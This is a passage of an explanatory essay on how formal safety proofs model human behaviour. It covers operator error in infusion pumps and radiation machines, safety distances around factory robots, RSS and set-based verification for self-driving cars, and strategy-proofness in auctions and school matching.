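Suppose the prescription calls for 15 minutes and the display shows 00, with the cursor under the last digit. The nurse can press Up five times, Left once, Up once and then Enter. She can also set the tens digit first, or overshoot, press Clear and start again. The task model is therefore a behavior bound. It allows her to reach the right number by any route, but does not allow her to press Enter while the number is wrong.

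Bolton checked that the pump never delivers patient-controlled doses without a delay between them. The proof succeeded with both models of the operator:

| Operator | States searched | Time |
|---|---|---|
| May press any button at any time | 78.8 billion | 129 seconds |
| Follows the task model | 1.5 billion | 10.6 hours |

The task model ruled out 98% of the states, but the search took almost 300 times as long. This type of model checker stores large sets of states as compact formulas, so a small but irregular set can take longer to search than a large, regular one. That may explain the slowdown, though Bolton left the question for later work.

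The proof in the first row holds whatever the operator does, so the task model added nothing to the guarantee for this requirement. The guarantee would hold even if the manual were a poor guide to what nurses do. But the proof can't be extended to the requirement that the pump delivers what the doctor prescribed, since an operator who may press anything may also enter the wrong number. Proving that requirement takes an assumption about the operator. Bolton, Siminiceanu and Bass (2011) write in *A Systematic Approach to Model Checking Human–Automation Interaction Using Task Analytic Models* that such a proof shows that the system is safe if operators adhere to the modeled behavior.

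### One mistake, then two

Bolton and Bass checked this harder requirement in *Generating Erroneous Human Behavior from Strategic Knowledge in Task Models*. Whenever their pump delivers medication, the dose, delay and hourly limit must match the prescription. To keep the model small, they replaced each number with "correct" or "incorrect", so the model can show that a delay is wrong but not by how much. The requirement held in all of the roughly 4.1 million states when the nurse followed the task model.

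They then added slips, which are mistakes people make through inattention even though they know the right procedure. The operator may skip an activity, repeat it or begin it at the wrong time. The model checker tries all possible slips, up to a maximum number that the analyst sets, so the analyst doesn't have to guess where a slip would be dangerous.

The model checker found a counterexample in 70 seconds when one slip was allowed. The nurse turns on the pump, sets the dose correctly and presses Enter. When the display asks for the delay, she presses Enter again without changing the value. She sets the hourly limit correctly and starts the treatment, and the pump runs with the wrong delay.

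Bolton and Bass tried two remedies. In one, the pump will not start until the nurse has gone through the prescription a second time. In the other, the pump stays the same but the hospital trains nurses to do this review. Both versions passed when the nurse could make one slip, after searches of 24 and 30 minutes, and both failed when she could make two. In the failure with the modified pump, she skips the delay during programming and again during the review. In the failure with the training rule, she skips the delay and then starts the treatment without reviewing the prescription.

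The training rule passes with one slip only because the model allows no second slip. A nurse who skips the delay has used up her one slip, so in the model she follows every later step perfectly, including the review. In a real hospital, an interruption that makes her skip the delay could easily make her forget the review too.

The first counterexamples with two slips had involved a stranger mistake, in which the pump prompts for the delay but the nurse acts as if it were prompting her to start or review the treatment. Bolton and Bass considered this unlikely and removed it from the model to see what else could go wrong. This is sensible when looking for design flaws, but if the model had then passed, the proof would have depended on nobody ever making that mistake.

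### How quickly the possibilities multiply

Bolton's dissertation also describes a method that works on single button presses. It replaces every action in the task model with a choice between the correct action, no action and any other action the operator could perform, including one just performed. Wrong actions can come before or after the correct one.

Suppose a task has ten steps, and at each step the nurse can press any of seven wrong buttons. There are 10 × 7 = 70 ways to make exactly one error. For two errors, there are 45 pairs of steps and 7 × 7 combinations for each pair, which makes 2,205 ways. For three, there are 120 × 343 = 41,160. Without a limit on the number of errors, there are 8¹⁰ possible runs, or about 1.07 billion.

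Many runs lead to the same state, so a model checker doesn't need to try each one separately. Even so, Bolton found that the number of states grew roughly exponentially with the number of errors allowed. A task with a single step and four available actions had 10 states without errors and 74,850 with up to four errors. In tests of the method based on slips, the number of states grew only in proportion to the number of errors allowed, which makes that method more practical for larger devices.

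Limiting the number of errors in the model changes the guarantee to "safe unless the operator makes more than k errors". How useful this is depends on how often operators exceed that limit. If each of ten steps independently goes wrong 1% of the time, about one run in 230 contains more than one error, and about one in 8,800 contains more than two. A hospital that programs 100 pumps a day would exceed a one-error limit every two or three days. Most of these runs might be harmless, but the proof doesn't cover them. Errors by a tired or distracted nurse also tend to cluster, so runs with multiple errors could be much more common than this calculation suggests.

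A proof with a low limit on operator errors is still useful for finding flaws. Bolton applied the method to a simple model of a radiation therapy machine that can fire a weak electron beam or a beam about 100 times stronger for X-rays. In X-ray mode, a spreader has to be in place to weaken the beam. The machine was safe if the operator made no errors. When the operator could make one error, the model checker found a fatal sequence in 38 seconds. The operator presses X (X-ray) instead of E (electron), notices the mistake, goes back, presses E, confirms and fires. The spreader has already moved out of the way, but the power has not yet dropped, so the patient gets the strong beam without the spreader.

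A very similar flaw in a real machine, the Therac-25, killed several people. Bolton changed the model so that the machine can't fire until the power is at the right level, and it then passed with one operator error after a search of 45,290 states. By Bolton's count, a model whose operator could press any key at any time had only 4,400 states, because it didn't have to track the operator's place in the task. If a requirement is about the machine rather than the operator's intentions, it's therefore worth trying first to prove that it holds whatever the operator does.

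### What the operator thinks the device is doing

Some mistakes come from a misunderstanding rather than a slip. In mode confusion, an operator loses track of which mode a device is in, so an action that would be right in one mode has an unexpected effect in another. Several research groups look for such cases by modeling both the device and the operator's understanding of how it works (the mental model). They then run the two models side by side and search for a state in which the models do not match.

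Bolton and colleagues describe how John Rushby used this method on the autopilot of the MD-88 airliner. The autopilot can change modes on its own as the aircraft nears a chosen altitude. A pilot who misunderstands these changes may expect the aircraft to level off when it will keep climbing, perhaps into another aircraft's airspace. Asaf Degani and Michael Heymann made similar comparisons for an autopilot and a car's cruise control. They also used the idea to design displays, with a procedure that merges device states the operator doesn't need to tell apart, as long as this causes no confusion. The display then has to show only the information that remains.

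The comparison depends on knowing the operator's mental model. Researchers have tried to reconstruct such models from questionnaires, but the psychologist Donald Norman argued that people's mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard to "run" in their heads. Two pilots may misunderstand the same autopilot in different ways, and a pilot's understanding may improve after a refresher course.

Designers can avoid this problem by checking the interface alone. In another infusion pump, José Campos and Michael Harrison found that pressing a function key could replace the message that the pump was delivering medication. Designers can see that this could mislead a nurse without modeling her, although the check can't show that it will. Masci, Rukšėnas and Curzon (2015) used model checking to find unpredictable behavior in the number entry of two commercial pumps, and verified design changes that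 removed it.

### Causes and probabilities of error

A cognitive model simulates the mental processes behind an action, such as memory, attention and the choice of a goal. Errors can emerge from the model, so analysts don't have to add them by hand. For example, a nurse might forget the last step of a task because she has already reached her goal. However, the best-known cognitive models, Soar and ACT-R, are large computer programs without a formal definition. Askarpour (2020) concludes in *How to Formally Model Human in Collaborative Robotics* that translating them for a model checker takes a lot of work and specialist training, and that existing translations are too closely tied to their original examples to reuse.

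Probabilistic models assign a probability to each error, which would help in choosing a limit. If skipping the delay is a thousand times as common as pressing a wrong button, a proof should allow for several skips before it allows for a second wrong button. But Askarpour finds that these probabilities depend heavily on the setting in which researchers collected the data, and that large, reliable data sets are scarce. Nurses on a quiet ward may make far fewer errors than nurses using the same pump in an emergency room.

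Wang and Pinto (2023), in *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems*, found other gaps in formal models of operators. Of the twelve groups of models they compared, only one handled probabilities and none covered trust. Two covered workload, but one of those had no verification results. Workload is hard to formalize because it has no agreed definition, and different ways of measuring it often disagree. Trust changes with experience. In experiments that Wang and Pinto cite, brief faults reduced people's trust in an automatic system even when the faults had no lasting effect on the system.

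These gaps matter for the pump because a new safety feature can change the operator's behavior. Researchers have found that people miss more failures of an automatic system when it is more reliable, and some attribute this to complacency. If the pump forces nurses to review every prescription, they may take less care when they first enter the numbers. Bolton and Bass compared the old and new pumps with the same limit on slips, so their model could not show this effect. This is a small-scale version of the Lucas critique, in which the pump's design takes the place of government policy.

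Wang and Pinto point out that when systems make more decisions themselves, designers also have to consider what information the operator believes the system has, and what the system assumes about the operator. Model checkers can already search workflows that include AI. Mercer, Pierson and Butler, in *2024 MCBK North American chapter meeting*, describe a demonstration with a home monitoring system in which patients, clinicians and AI software share the work. The workflow must ensure that somebody is always aware of a patient's risk in time to act.

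### Evidence about real operators

Radar data showed how often pilots met the assumption in the collision avoidance proof. Bolton and Bass report no similar comparison for the pump. They didn't test whether nurses follow the task in the manual, how often they make more than one slip, or whether the generated slips resemble real ones. *Model-Based Dependability Analysis of Programmable Drug Infusion Pumps* (2011) takes its models of operators' mistakes from human-factors studies, which makes them more realistic but doesn't show that the list of mistakes is complete.

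As with the simulated pedestrians, a counterexample can reveal a design flaw even without such data, because a designer can ask some nurses to try the sequence. But a safety proof that relies on the manual is weak evidence that real nurses will use the pump safely.

The assumption is also hard to monitor. A robot can measure a pedestrian's speed, but a pump can't detect that someone entered 50 minutes instead of 15, because it has no record of the prescription. A log of button presses would expose the error only if someone compared it with the prescription afterward.

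If the hospital's computer sent the prescription directly to the pump, the nurse would not have to copy the numbers, and the proof would not need to model that step. The proof would still have to assume that the prescription was right and that the pump was connected to the right patient. In Bolton and Bass's model, the prescription is always correct. *Applying healthcare failure mode and effect analysis to enhance patient-controlled analgesia* describes how a hospital team looked for weak points in its whole procedure, without formal methods, and identified six major ones. The team's remedies included checking the patient's information and the pump's connection before moving the patient, which a model of the buttons and display would not cover.

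## Road traffic and robots: limits on behavior in place of predictions

Carmakers can't remove other people from the road. Engineers who want to prove that a car or a factory robot is safe often assume limits on people's behavior, such as a top speed or a maximum braking rate. Sensors can easily check whether people stay within these limits, but choosing the limits is hard. A limit that covers everything people can physically do may leave the machine unable to move, while a tighter one covers only people who behave reasonably.

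### The factory rule

In many factories, a light curtain or laser scanner stops a machine when somebody comes too close. The international standard ISO 13855 sets the distance at which this has to happen. Its current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), replaced one from 2010. Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*, a guide from a manufacturer of safety equipment, gives the basic formula as

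S = K · T + D + Z

S is the distance between the edge of the monitored zone and the danger. K is the speed at which a person approaches, which is 1.6 meters per second for walking and 2 meters per second for a moving arm. T is the time from detection until the machine has stopped. D is how far a hand or arm can reach past the sensor before it reacts, and Z covers measurement errors and similar allowances. For mobile machines, the formula has an extra term for the distance the machine travels before it stops.

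DGUV's *3D detection zone* (2026), a guide from the German accident insurers, gives the example of a robot arm that stops within 0.3 seconds. In that time, a walking person covers 480 millimeters. The sensor detects objects at least 55 millimeters thick, so a forearm can reach 388 millimeters into the zone unnoticed. Adding 50 millimeters for measurement error and 55 for detection brings the required distance to 973 millimeters. A sensor that detects only objects of 70 millimeters or more could miss a whole arm, which raises the required distance to 1,450 millimeters.

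The formula assumes that the worker is walking, though it doesn't predict where she is going. The standard excludes running, jumping and falling, and applies only to people aged 14 and over. For someone running at 3 meters per second, the required distance in the example would be about 1,390 millimeters. With the sensor set for 973 millimeters, a runner could reach the robot while it was still moving.

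The German insurers confirmed the assumed speeds in a test with 20 people who did assembly work next to a virtual robot. The evidence is modest because the task was routine and the robot couldn't hurt anyone. The 2010 edition also assumed that the monitored zone could safely begin 300 millimeters above the floor, but 41 of 43 school pupils managed to crawl through a gap of that height. Only one got through at 200 millimeters. The 2024 edition sets 200 millimeters as the maximum for detecting whole bodies, unless a risk assessment shows that 300 is low enough.

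The tests also showed that some people keep an extra distance from the zone, while others take the shortest route and accept that the machine will stop, as long as this doesn't reduce production much. DGUV therefore recommends fitting the zone closely to the hazard. A larger safety margin can get in workers' way and give them a reason to bypass the zone, which makes the assumption behind it less reliable.

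### A safe following distance

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) applies the same idea to traffic. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua developed it at Mobileye, a driver-assistance technology company, and presented it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). They argue that test drives can't provide enough evidence of safety. Human drivers cause about one death per million hours, and the paper suggests that society will expect automated cars to be a thousand times safer. Showing this would take roughly 30 billion miles of driving, which would have to be repeated after every change to the planning software.

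The simplest case is one car following another in a single lane. Let v be the follower's speed and u the leader's. The leader brakes at a rate of at most B. The follower takes time ρ to react and may accelerate at up to a during that time. It then brakes at a rate of at least b, which is lower than B.

During the reaction time, the follower covers at most vρ + aρ²/2 and reaches a speed of at most v + aρ. Braking from that speed takes at most (v + aρ)²/2b. The leader travels at least u²/2B before it stops. If the cars don't touch by the time both have stopped, they don't touch earlier either, because once the leader is the slower car, the gap only shrinks. The safe distance is therefore

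d = vρ + aρ²/2 + (v + aρ)²/2b − u²/2B

or zero if this is negative.

Suppose both cars are traveling at 30 meters per second (67 miles per hour), the reaction time is one second, and the follower may accelerate at 3 meters per second squared.

| Follower brakes at no less than | Leader brakes at no more than 8 m/s² | Leader may stop instantly |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 111 m | 168 m |
| 6 m/s² | 66 m | 122 m |

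Whether the proof is usable depends on the limits chosen. If all cars are 5 meters long and keep 111 meters apart, a lane carries about 930 cars an hour. At 66 meters it carries about 1,520, and at 45 meters about 2,160. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that highway drivers often keep much less than 45 meters apart. Assuming the lead car can stop instantly would make the proof hold for every possible lead car, but they reject this assumption because traffic could no longer flow normally.

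If the leader brakes harder than the limit, the theorem no longer applies. Suppose the follower stays 66 meters back and the leader brakes at 10 meters per second squared instead of 8. In the worst case the model allows, the follower hits the stopped leader at about 12 meters per second (26 miles per hour). That case assumes the follower accelerates for a full second and then brakes at 6. If it holds its speed for that second and then brakes at 8, it stops 25 meters behind the leader. As with slow responses to collision warnings in aircraft, breaking the assumption often does no harm, because the other worst cases rarely happen at the same time.

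The proof extends from one braking maneuver to a whole journey by induction. A situation counts as dangerous once the gap falls below d. The follower must then start braking within the reaction time ρ and continue until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. No collision can happen while the gap is safe, and the formula guarantees that none happens while the follower is responding. The same argument applies to each later dangerous situation. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) checked this part of RSS in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. It also derived monitors that measure how well simulated driving agrees with the model.

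### Never the cause of a collision

A car that keeps a safe distance from the one ahead can still be hit from behind. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a car on a highway with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides. Any of those cars can hit it no matter what it does, and a car that had to avoid such situations would have to stay parked. RSS therefore requires only that the car never cause a collision.

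This requirement comes from the legal duty of care, which obliges people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS formalizes this duty by defining dangerous situations and the proper response to each. A car that doesn't respond properly is responsible for the resulting collision. The paper proves that no collisions happen if every road user responds properly.

In the terms of guaranteed safe AI, RSS changes both the world model and the safety specification. The world model includes a limit on how hard the car in front brakes, and the specification requires only that the self-driving car never cause an accident. Suppose a pedestrian is waiting at a red light while the car approaches on green. RSS lets the car assume that she will stay on the sidewalk. If she steps out while the car still has room to stop, it must brake. If she steps out later and the car hits her,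 the guarantee still holds even though she is hurt, because the car isn't responsible.

In some collisions, nobody involved is clearly responsible. Suppose a car swerves at the last moment to avoid a stopped vehicle, and the car behind it crashes into that vehicle. RSS allows the second car to assume that the first is keeping a safe distance from whatever is ahead. The first car breaks this rule but isn't in the collision.

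The limits on pedestrians also include assumptions about good conduct. In one of the paper's examples, a person standing on a residential street needs a safety distance of only 50 centimeters. She may accelerate at 2 meters per second squared for half a second, which takes her 25 centimeters, and then stops within another 25. This assumes that she notices the danger and stops, whereas the pedestrian in the corridor proof was free to walk straight at the robot. The RSS guarantee for pedestrians therefore depends partly on people wanting to avoid a collision, as well as on how fast they can move.

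Duty of care also depends on local custom. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expresses the obligations in RSS as formal logic, says the line between assertive and aggressive driving depends on what a society accepts. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the numbers in RSS, such as the braking limit. This would settle who is at fault when a driver brakes harder than the limit, but it wouldn't stop drivers from doing so.

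In 2022, the engineering association IEEE published standard 2846, which defines a minimum set of assumptions such models should make about the "reasonably foreseeable" behavior of other road users in common driving situations. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), these assumptions concern how vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists move, including their speed and acceleration. They are meant to make driving safer without restricting the automated car more than necessary.

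Developers still have to choose values for the limits on behavior. A companion document, IEEE (2024), describes how to find suitable values, update them as a situation develops and check them against the output of the safety model. IEEE's working group notes that following this document doesn't guarantee the safety of the whole system. An amendment to the main standard came out in 2025.

### Checking plans against every legal move

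RSS gives a separate rule for each type of situation. Set-based prediction instead calculates everywhere other road users could legally reach in the next few seconds and checks whether the car's plan avoids those places. Pek, Manzinger and colleagues (2020), in *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, call the resulting guarantee "legal safety", meaning that the car never causes an accident as long as other road users follow the traffic rules.

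In *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, Koschi and Althoff (2020) use several simple models to calculate where other road users could legally go. One limits only acceleration, another only speed, and others assume that vehicles stay on the road or respect right of way. Each model is a sound overapproximation of legal behavior, so the region where they overlap still contains every legal move but is much smaller than any one model's region. The program adds "phantom" road users wherever a parked truck or a building could be hiding someone.

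The region still grows quickly. If a vehicle can accelerate or brake at 5 meters per second squared, its position is uncertain by 2.5 meters in every direction after one second and by 40 meters after four, before the other limits reduce these distances. A planner that had to avoid the whole region for the length of a normal plan would reject many harmless plans.

Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, deal with this by proving only a short part of each plan:

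1. An ordinary planner proposes a comfortable path, based on what other people will most likely do.
2. The verifier finds the latest point on this path at which the car can still escape every legal move.
3. From that point, it plans an emergency maneuver that ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. The car follows the path only if all of this succeeds. Otherwise it carries out the emergency maneuver from the previous round.

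The car starts with a safe maneuver and gives it up only when it has another, so one is always available. Mistakes by the ordinary planner therefore affect comfort but not the guarantee. In one test, Pek and Althoff used a planner that swerved and changed speed at random, and the car still stopped in front of an obstacle. *SanDRA* (2025) uses the same combination of set-based prediction and emergency maneuvers to check driving decisions made by a large language model, without requiring any proof about the model itself.

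The car remained safe in all 127 of Pek and Althoff's test drives. In the drives they describe, the obstacles and people were foam dummies or simulated. To see how often the method would intervene in real traffic, they applied it to recordings of a human driver on a 17-kilometer route near Munich. On the drive with the most interventions, it rejected the driver's motion in 101 of 6,157 checks, or 1.6%.

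| Reason for the intervention | Number |
|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 |
| Too much uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 |
| Pedestrian suddenly in the lane | 3 |
| Right-of-way rules missing from the model | 33 |
| Failure of the optimization program | 14 |
| Vehicle leaving the mapped area | 7 |

Pek and Althoff count the first three reasons as justified and the others as false alarms. The longest false alarm lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. Together, all 101 interventions would take up roughly 23 seconds of an average 23-minute drive. Most of the false alarms came from a missing rule, so a more restrictive model of other drivers would have prevented them, but that model would assume that everyone respects the right of way.

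Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that other people follow common-sense rules. Their own guarantee has a similar weakness, since it assumes that people obey traffic law and stay within set limits of motion. Their driver violated the safe distance 26 times on a single drive, which shows how often ordinary drivers break such rules.

Some of the limits in their tests are also tight. Koschi and Althoff assume that pedestrians move at no more than 2 meters per second and accelerate at no more than 0.6 meters per second squared, so a person standing still would need over three seconds to reach that speed. The limit on other vehicles' braking is 5 meters per second squared, compared with 8 in the RSS example above. They give ISO 13855 as one source for the cap on pedestrian speed, but that standard excludes running and children under 14, both of which are common on residential streets.

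Developers can set looser limits, and when the program detects someone breaking a limit, it can relax or drop that limit for that person. This adjustment makes the rest of the encounter safer, but it may come too late for the first few meters, as with the jogger who rounded the corner faster than the delivery robot's model allowed.

### Frozen robots and people who adapt

In a crowd, even a moderate limit can stop a robot altogether. Suppose a mobile robot may move only when everyone is at least one meter away, roughly the distance in the factory example. If people are scattered at random with one person per square meter, the nearest is on average half a meter away, so the robot stops and may never start again. Roboticists call this the freezing robot problem.

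Driving more slowly shortens the robot's stopping distance, but people can still walk toward it during its reaction time. People get through crowds because others make room for them. A robot can rely on this too, but its designers then need a model of how people cooperate, and the proof no longer covers someone who hasn't noticed the robot.

*Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification* (2018) found that gentle emergency braking makes a car too cautious. The car takes longer to stop, so the verifier has to check further into the future, and the regions the car must avoid grow. From 14 meters per second, a car needs 3.5 seconds to stop if it brakes at 4 meters per second squared, and 7 seconds if it brakes at 2. The paper uses 4 as a compromise, which makes emergency stops rough for passengers but reduces the number of unnecessary stops.

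Caution can also change how other people behave. A car that leaves a 66-meter gap on a busy highway encourages other drivers to move into it, and it has to fall back each time they do. Pedestrians who learn that driverless cars always stop may cross in front of them more readily, just as some factory workers walk through a machine's zone because they know it will stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues worry that overly defensive cars would confuse human drivers and block traffic.

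They also argue against relying on simulation, because people react to how the car drives. A simulator may predict the accident rate of one driving program almost perfectly. But if the next version occasionally does something odd that confuses human drivers, the simulator may miss the resulting accidents, because nobody had observed how people react to that behavior. This is the Lucas critique applied to traffic, with the driving program as the policy.

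Physical limits are much less exposed to this problem than predictions are. A pedestrian who learns that a car will yield still can't run any faster, and a driver who learns it doesn't get better brakes. Legal limits are more exposed, because people can decide to cut in more closely or ignore red lights more often. Engineers add legal limits to their models because physical limits alone are too loose for a usable proof, but legal limits are the assumptions people are most likely to break as they get used to automated cars.

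The Munich recordings can't show how much this matters. A human drove the car, and the verifier's interventions existed only in the later analysis, so other drivers never reacted to them. In real traffic, a car that brakes for no visible reason may be hit from behind. Under a guarantee of legal safety, that collision would usually count as the other driver's fault.

### Collisions outside the guarantee

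A January 2025 crash in San Francisco illustrates what these guarantees leave out. A speeding car ran into several vehicles waiting at a traffic light, including an empty driverless taxi from Waymo, and a person in another car died. The taxi was standing still, so no following distance or emergency maneuver could have protected it. The crash would violate a specification of "no collisions" but not one of "never the cause."

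In January 2026, a Waymo taxi hit a child who had run into the street from behind a double-parked SUV near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the car had braked from about 17 miles per hour to under 6 before the impact, and that the child's injuries were minor. A safety proof for this situation depends on what the model assumes about people the car can't see. RSS allows a car to assume that a hidden pedestrian won't suddenly run into its path. Koschi and Althoff's phantom pedestrians require the car to allow for a hidden pedestrian running out, but only up to an assumed top speed.

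To allow for a running child, a car would have to pass parked vehicles at walking speed. Suppose a child appears 1.5 meters from the car's path, running at 3 meters per second, and the car must have stopped by the time she reaches the path half a second later. If the car needs 0.3 seconds to react and then brakes at 8 meters per second squared, it can pass the parked vehicles at no more than 1.6 meters per second, which is the walking speed in the factory standard.

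## Auctions and protocols built for self-interested or hostile participants

Designers of auctions, school admission systems and payment networks write the rules that participants follow, whereas carmakers have to take other road users as they are. Well-chosen rules reduce how much the designers need to know about participants. Some rules make honesty each participant's best strategy, and others preserve a property of the system even when someone is trying to break it.

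### Why honesty pays in a second-price auction

In a second-price auction, everyone submits one sealed bid. The highest bidder wins but pays only the second-highest bid. The economist William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder can't do better than to bid exactly what the item is worth to her.

Let v be the item's value to a bidder and m the highest bid from anyone else. If she wins, she pays m and gains v − m, so she wants to win when m is below v and lose when it is above. Bidding v always achieves this. Bidding more than v changes the result only if m lies between v and her bid, in which case she wins at a loss. Bidding less than v changes the result only if m lies between her bid and v, in which case she misses a gain.

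Suppose a painting is worth $100 to a bidder in a second-price auction, where the winner pays the highest losing bid. If the highest other bid is $80, an honest bid of $100 wins and she gains $20. A bid of $120 would gain her the same $20, but if a rival bid $110, she would win the painting at a $10 loss. If she bid $90 and a rival bid $95, she would miss the $5 gain from bidding honestly.

Economists call a rule strategy-proof if no participant can gain by misreporting preferences, whatever the others do. The proof above needs no model of the other bidders, because it holds whether m comes from a bidder who is well informed, mistaken or hostile. A bank supervisor does have to consider how banks will behave, because a bank can gain by understating its risk estimates.

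But this theorem is about incentives, and to predict behavior it would also have to assume that bidders know what the item is worth to them, care only about their gain in this auction, and recognize the best strategy.

Even a company running an auction can get the best strategy wrong. According to *Designing Simple Mechanisms* (2024), Google wrongly told its early advertisers that they should bid their true value. In Google's auction, several advertisers win positions on the page, and each pays the next bid below its own for every click. Suppose a click is worth $10 to an advertiser and the other bids are $8 and $2. If the advertiser bids $10, it wins the top position and pays $8 for each of 200 clicks, gaining $400. If it bids $5, it wins the second position and pays $2 for each of 180 clicks, gaining $1,440.

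### Computer-checked proofs

Vickrey's argument takes a few lines, but auctions of many items need much longer proofs. *Computer-aided Verification in Mechanism Design* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2015) treats honesty as a relation between two runs of a program that calculates a bidder's gain. In the first run she reports her true values, and in the second she reports anything she likes. If the first gain is always at least as large as the second, she can't profit from lying. A tool presented in *Higher-Order Approximate Relational Refinement Types for Mechanism Design and Differential Privacy* (Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues, 2014) automates most of the proof, and the researchers completed the hardest steps by hand in two proof assistants.

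They verified the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, which extends the second-price rule to many items by charging each winner the value the other bidders lose because she takes part. They also verified a method that turns any procedure for choosing an outcome into one where participants do best on average by reporting their preferences honestly. The second guarantee depends on a predictive model of people, because it assumes the other participants' preferences follow a known probability distribution.

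*Proving soundness of combinatorial Vickrey auctions and generating verified executable code* (Caminati, Kerber and colleagues, 2013) proved other properties of the VCG auction. Every valid set of bids leads to exactly one outcome, the auction never sells an item twice, and nobody pays a negative price. These are any-behavior guarantees, so they hold even if every bidder is confused. The theorem prover then generated a working program from the verified definitions. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) describes a check that took a quarter of a second to confirm strategy-proofness for a Vickrey auction with any number of bidders, after a manual proof had justified simplifying the problem.

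Barthe and his coauthors hope that computer-checked proofs will also persuade participants, who could run a proof checker without understanding the proof. They quote a study of school choice in Denver and New Orleans, where officials told parents to list schools in their true order of preference. Many parents had heard this advice, but few trusted it. A checked proof may not help much, because a parent who distrusts the school district would still have to trust that the proof describes the system the district really uses.

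### Overbidding in the laboratory

*Information Impact and Allocation Rules in Auctions with Affiliated Private Values* (Levin, Kagel and Harstad, 1987) compared second-price auctions with clock auctions, in which the price rises steadily and bidders drop out until one is left. A bidder who knows her own value should bid that amount in a second-price auction and drop out at that price in a clock auction, so both formats should produce the same price. Prices soon settled near the predicted level in the clock auctions but averaged 11% above it in the second-price auctions.

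In *Independent Private Value Auctions*, Kagel and Levin (1993) gave each student a random value between $0 and $28.30 for an imaginary item. In second-price auctions with five bidders, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were within five cents of it and 6% were below. Only two of 21 students finished with at least five bids in a row that exactly equaled their values. The student with the highest value won 79% of the auctions, but would have won all of them if everyone had bid their value.

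EconPort's *English Auction and Second-Price Sealed-Bid Auction* attributes overbidding to the illusion that a higher bid improves the chance of winning at no real cost, since the winner pays only the second-highest bid. Experience does little to correct this, because winners in the five-bidder auctions lost money only about a quarter of the time.

The economist Shengwu Li proposed a stricter standard than strategy-proofness, requiring that each participant have an obviously best strategy. A strategy is obviously best if, at any point where a participant could first depart from it, the worst result of keeping to it is at least as good as the best result of departing. A clock auction meets this standard. A bidder who stays in only while the price is below her value can't lose money, and quitting earlier gets her nothing. A second-price auction doesn't meet it, because an honest bid may win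 nothing while a higher one may win at a good price. To see that honesty is better, a bidder has to compare the two bids for each possible set of rival bids.

Li tested the idea on 144 students in groups of four. They bid for money prizes in one of the two auction formats. They also played a game that gave out four prizes in order of priority. In that game, they either submitted ranked lists or took turns choosing from the remaining prizes.

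| Measure | Sealed bids or ranked lists | Clock or taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 1–5 | $8.04 | $3.19 |
| Average error in the auction price, rounds 6–10 | $4.99 | $1.77 |
| Prize games that didn't end as honest choices would | 36% | 7% |

The winner's expected profit under honest bidding was only about $4, so the errors in the sealed-bid auctions were large.

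Researchers in Berlin later repeated the auctions with three intermediate formats. In one, students submitted sealed bids and then watched a clock play them out. After the first few rounds, the clock display produced about half of the improvement. Seeing how many rivals were still bidding accounted for almost 40%, and the chance to decide live, which Li's standard requires, added a statistically insignificant 12%. The formal property may therefore not be what causes the better behavior.

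### Applicants who misreport

Many school systems, and the American program that assigns new doctors to hospitals, use a procedure called deferred acceptance. Each applicant applies to her first choice. Each school provisionally keeps the best applicants it has places for and rejects the rest, who then apply to their next choice. This repeats until no rejected applicant has a school left to try. A school can drop an applicant it was keeping when a better one applies, so nobody loses a place by trying a more popular school first. The standard version is strategy-proof for applicants.

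Rees-Jones and Skowronek (2018), in *An Experimental Investigation of Preference Misrepresentation in the Residency Match*, tested 1,714 medical students just after they had submitted their lists for the real match. The students ranked five imaginary hospitals, each worth a gift card of a different value, and 23.3% failed to rank them in order of value. These students earned $18.20 on average, compared with $22.80 for the others. Part of that gap arose because students randomly given low test scores misreported more often.

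Real applicants behave similarly. Hassidim, Romm and Shorrer, in *"Strategic" Behavior in a Strategy-proof Environment*, studied applicants to psychology programs in Israel, some of which offered the same place with or without funding. The funding came with no conditions, but 137 of 704 relevant lists (19.5%) ranked the unfunded place higher or left out the funded one. Many of these errors probably did not affect where the applicant was placed, since they were twice as common among applicants whom no program would accept.

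Explaining the procedure isn't enough to make people rank their options honestly. Gonczarowski, Heffetz and colleagues (2024), in *Describing Deferred Acceptance and Strategyproofness to Participants*, gave 542 people one of five descriptions and then had them rank prizes for money. After training in the traditional description, 76% could work out their result without a mistake on the first attempt, but participants in that group ranked the prizes honestly only 56% of the time, compared with 48% for those given almost no explanation. The best description explained that other people's lists determine which prizes a participant can get, and that she receives whichever of these she ranked highest. It omitted the mechanics, and participants who read it still ranked honestly only 59% of the time. However, among participants in any group who scored above roughly 75 to 80% on a test of understanding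 strategy-proofness, rates of honest ranking were mostly between 80 and 100%.

Li's stricter standard doesn't help here. Rees-Jones and Skowronek note that no procedure can meet it and also guarantee a stable match, one in which no applicant and hospital would both prefer each other to what they got. Some applicants may also have unusual preferences rather than mistaken beliefs. A student who would be badly disappointed to miss her first choice may prefer to list a safer hospital first, and for her the procedure isn't strategy-proof.

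Designers sometimes add a rule that violates the theorem's assumptions. *The Walras-Bowley Lecture* (2025) names admission systems in Chicago, Singapore, Turkey and Japan that limit how many choices an applicant may list. *Allocating Students to Schools* (2025) explains that deferred acceptance is not strategy-proof under such a limit. An applicant who may list only three schools, and has no chance at her three favorites, could end up without a place, so she has good reason to drop one of them for a school more likely to admit her.

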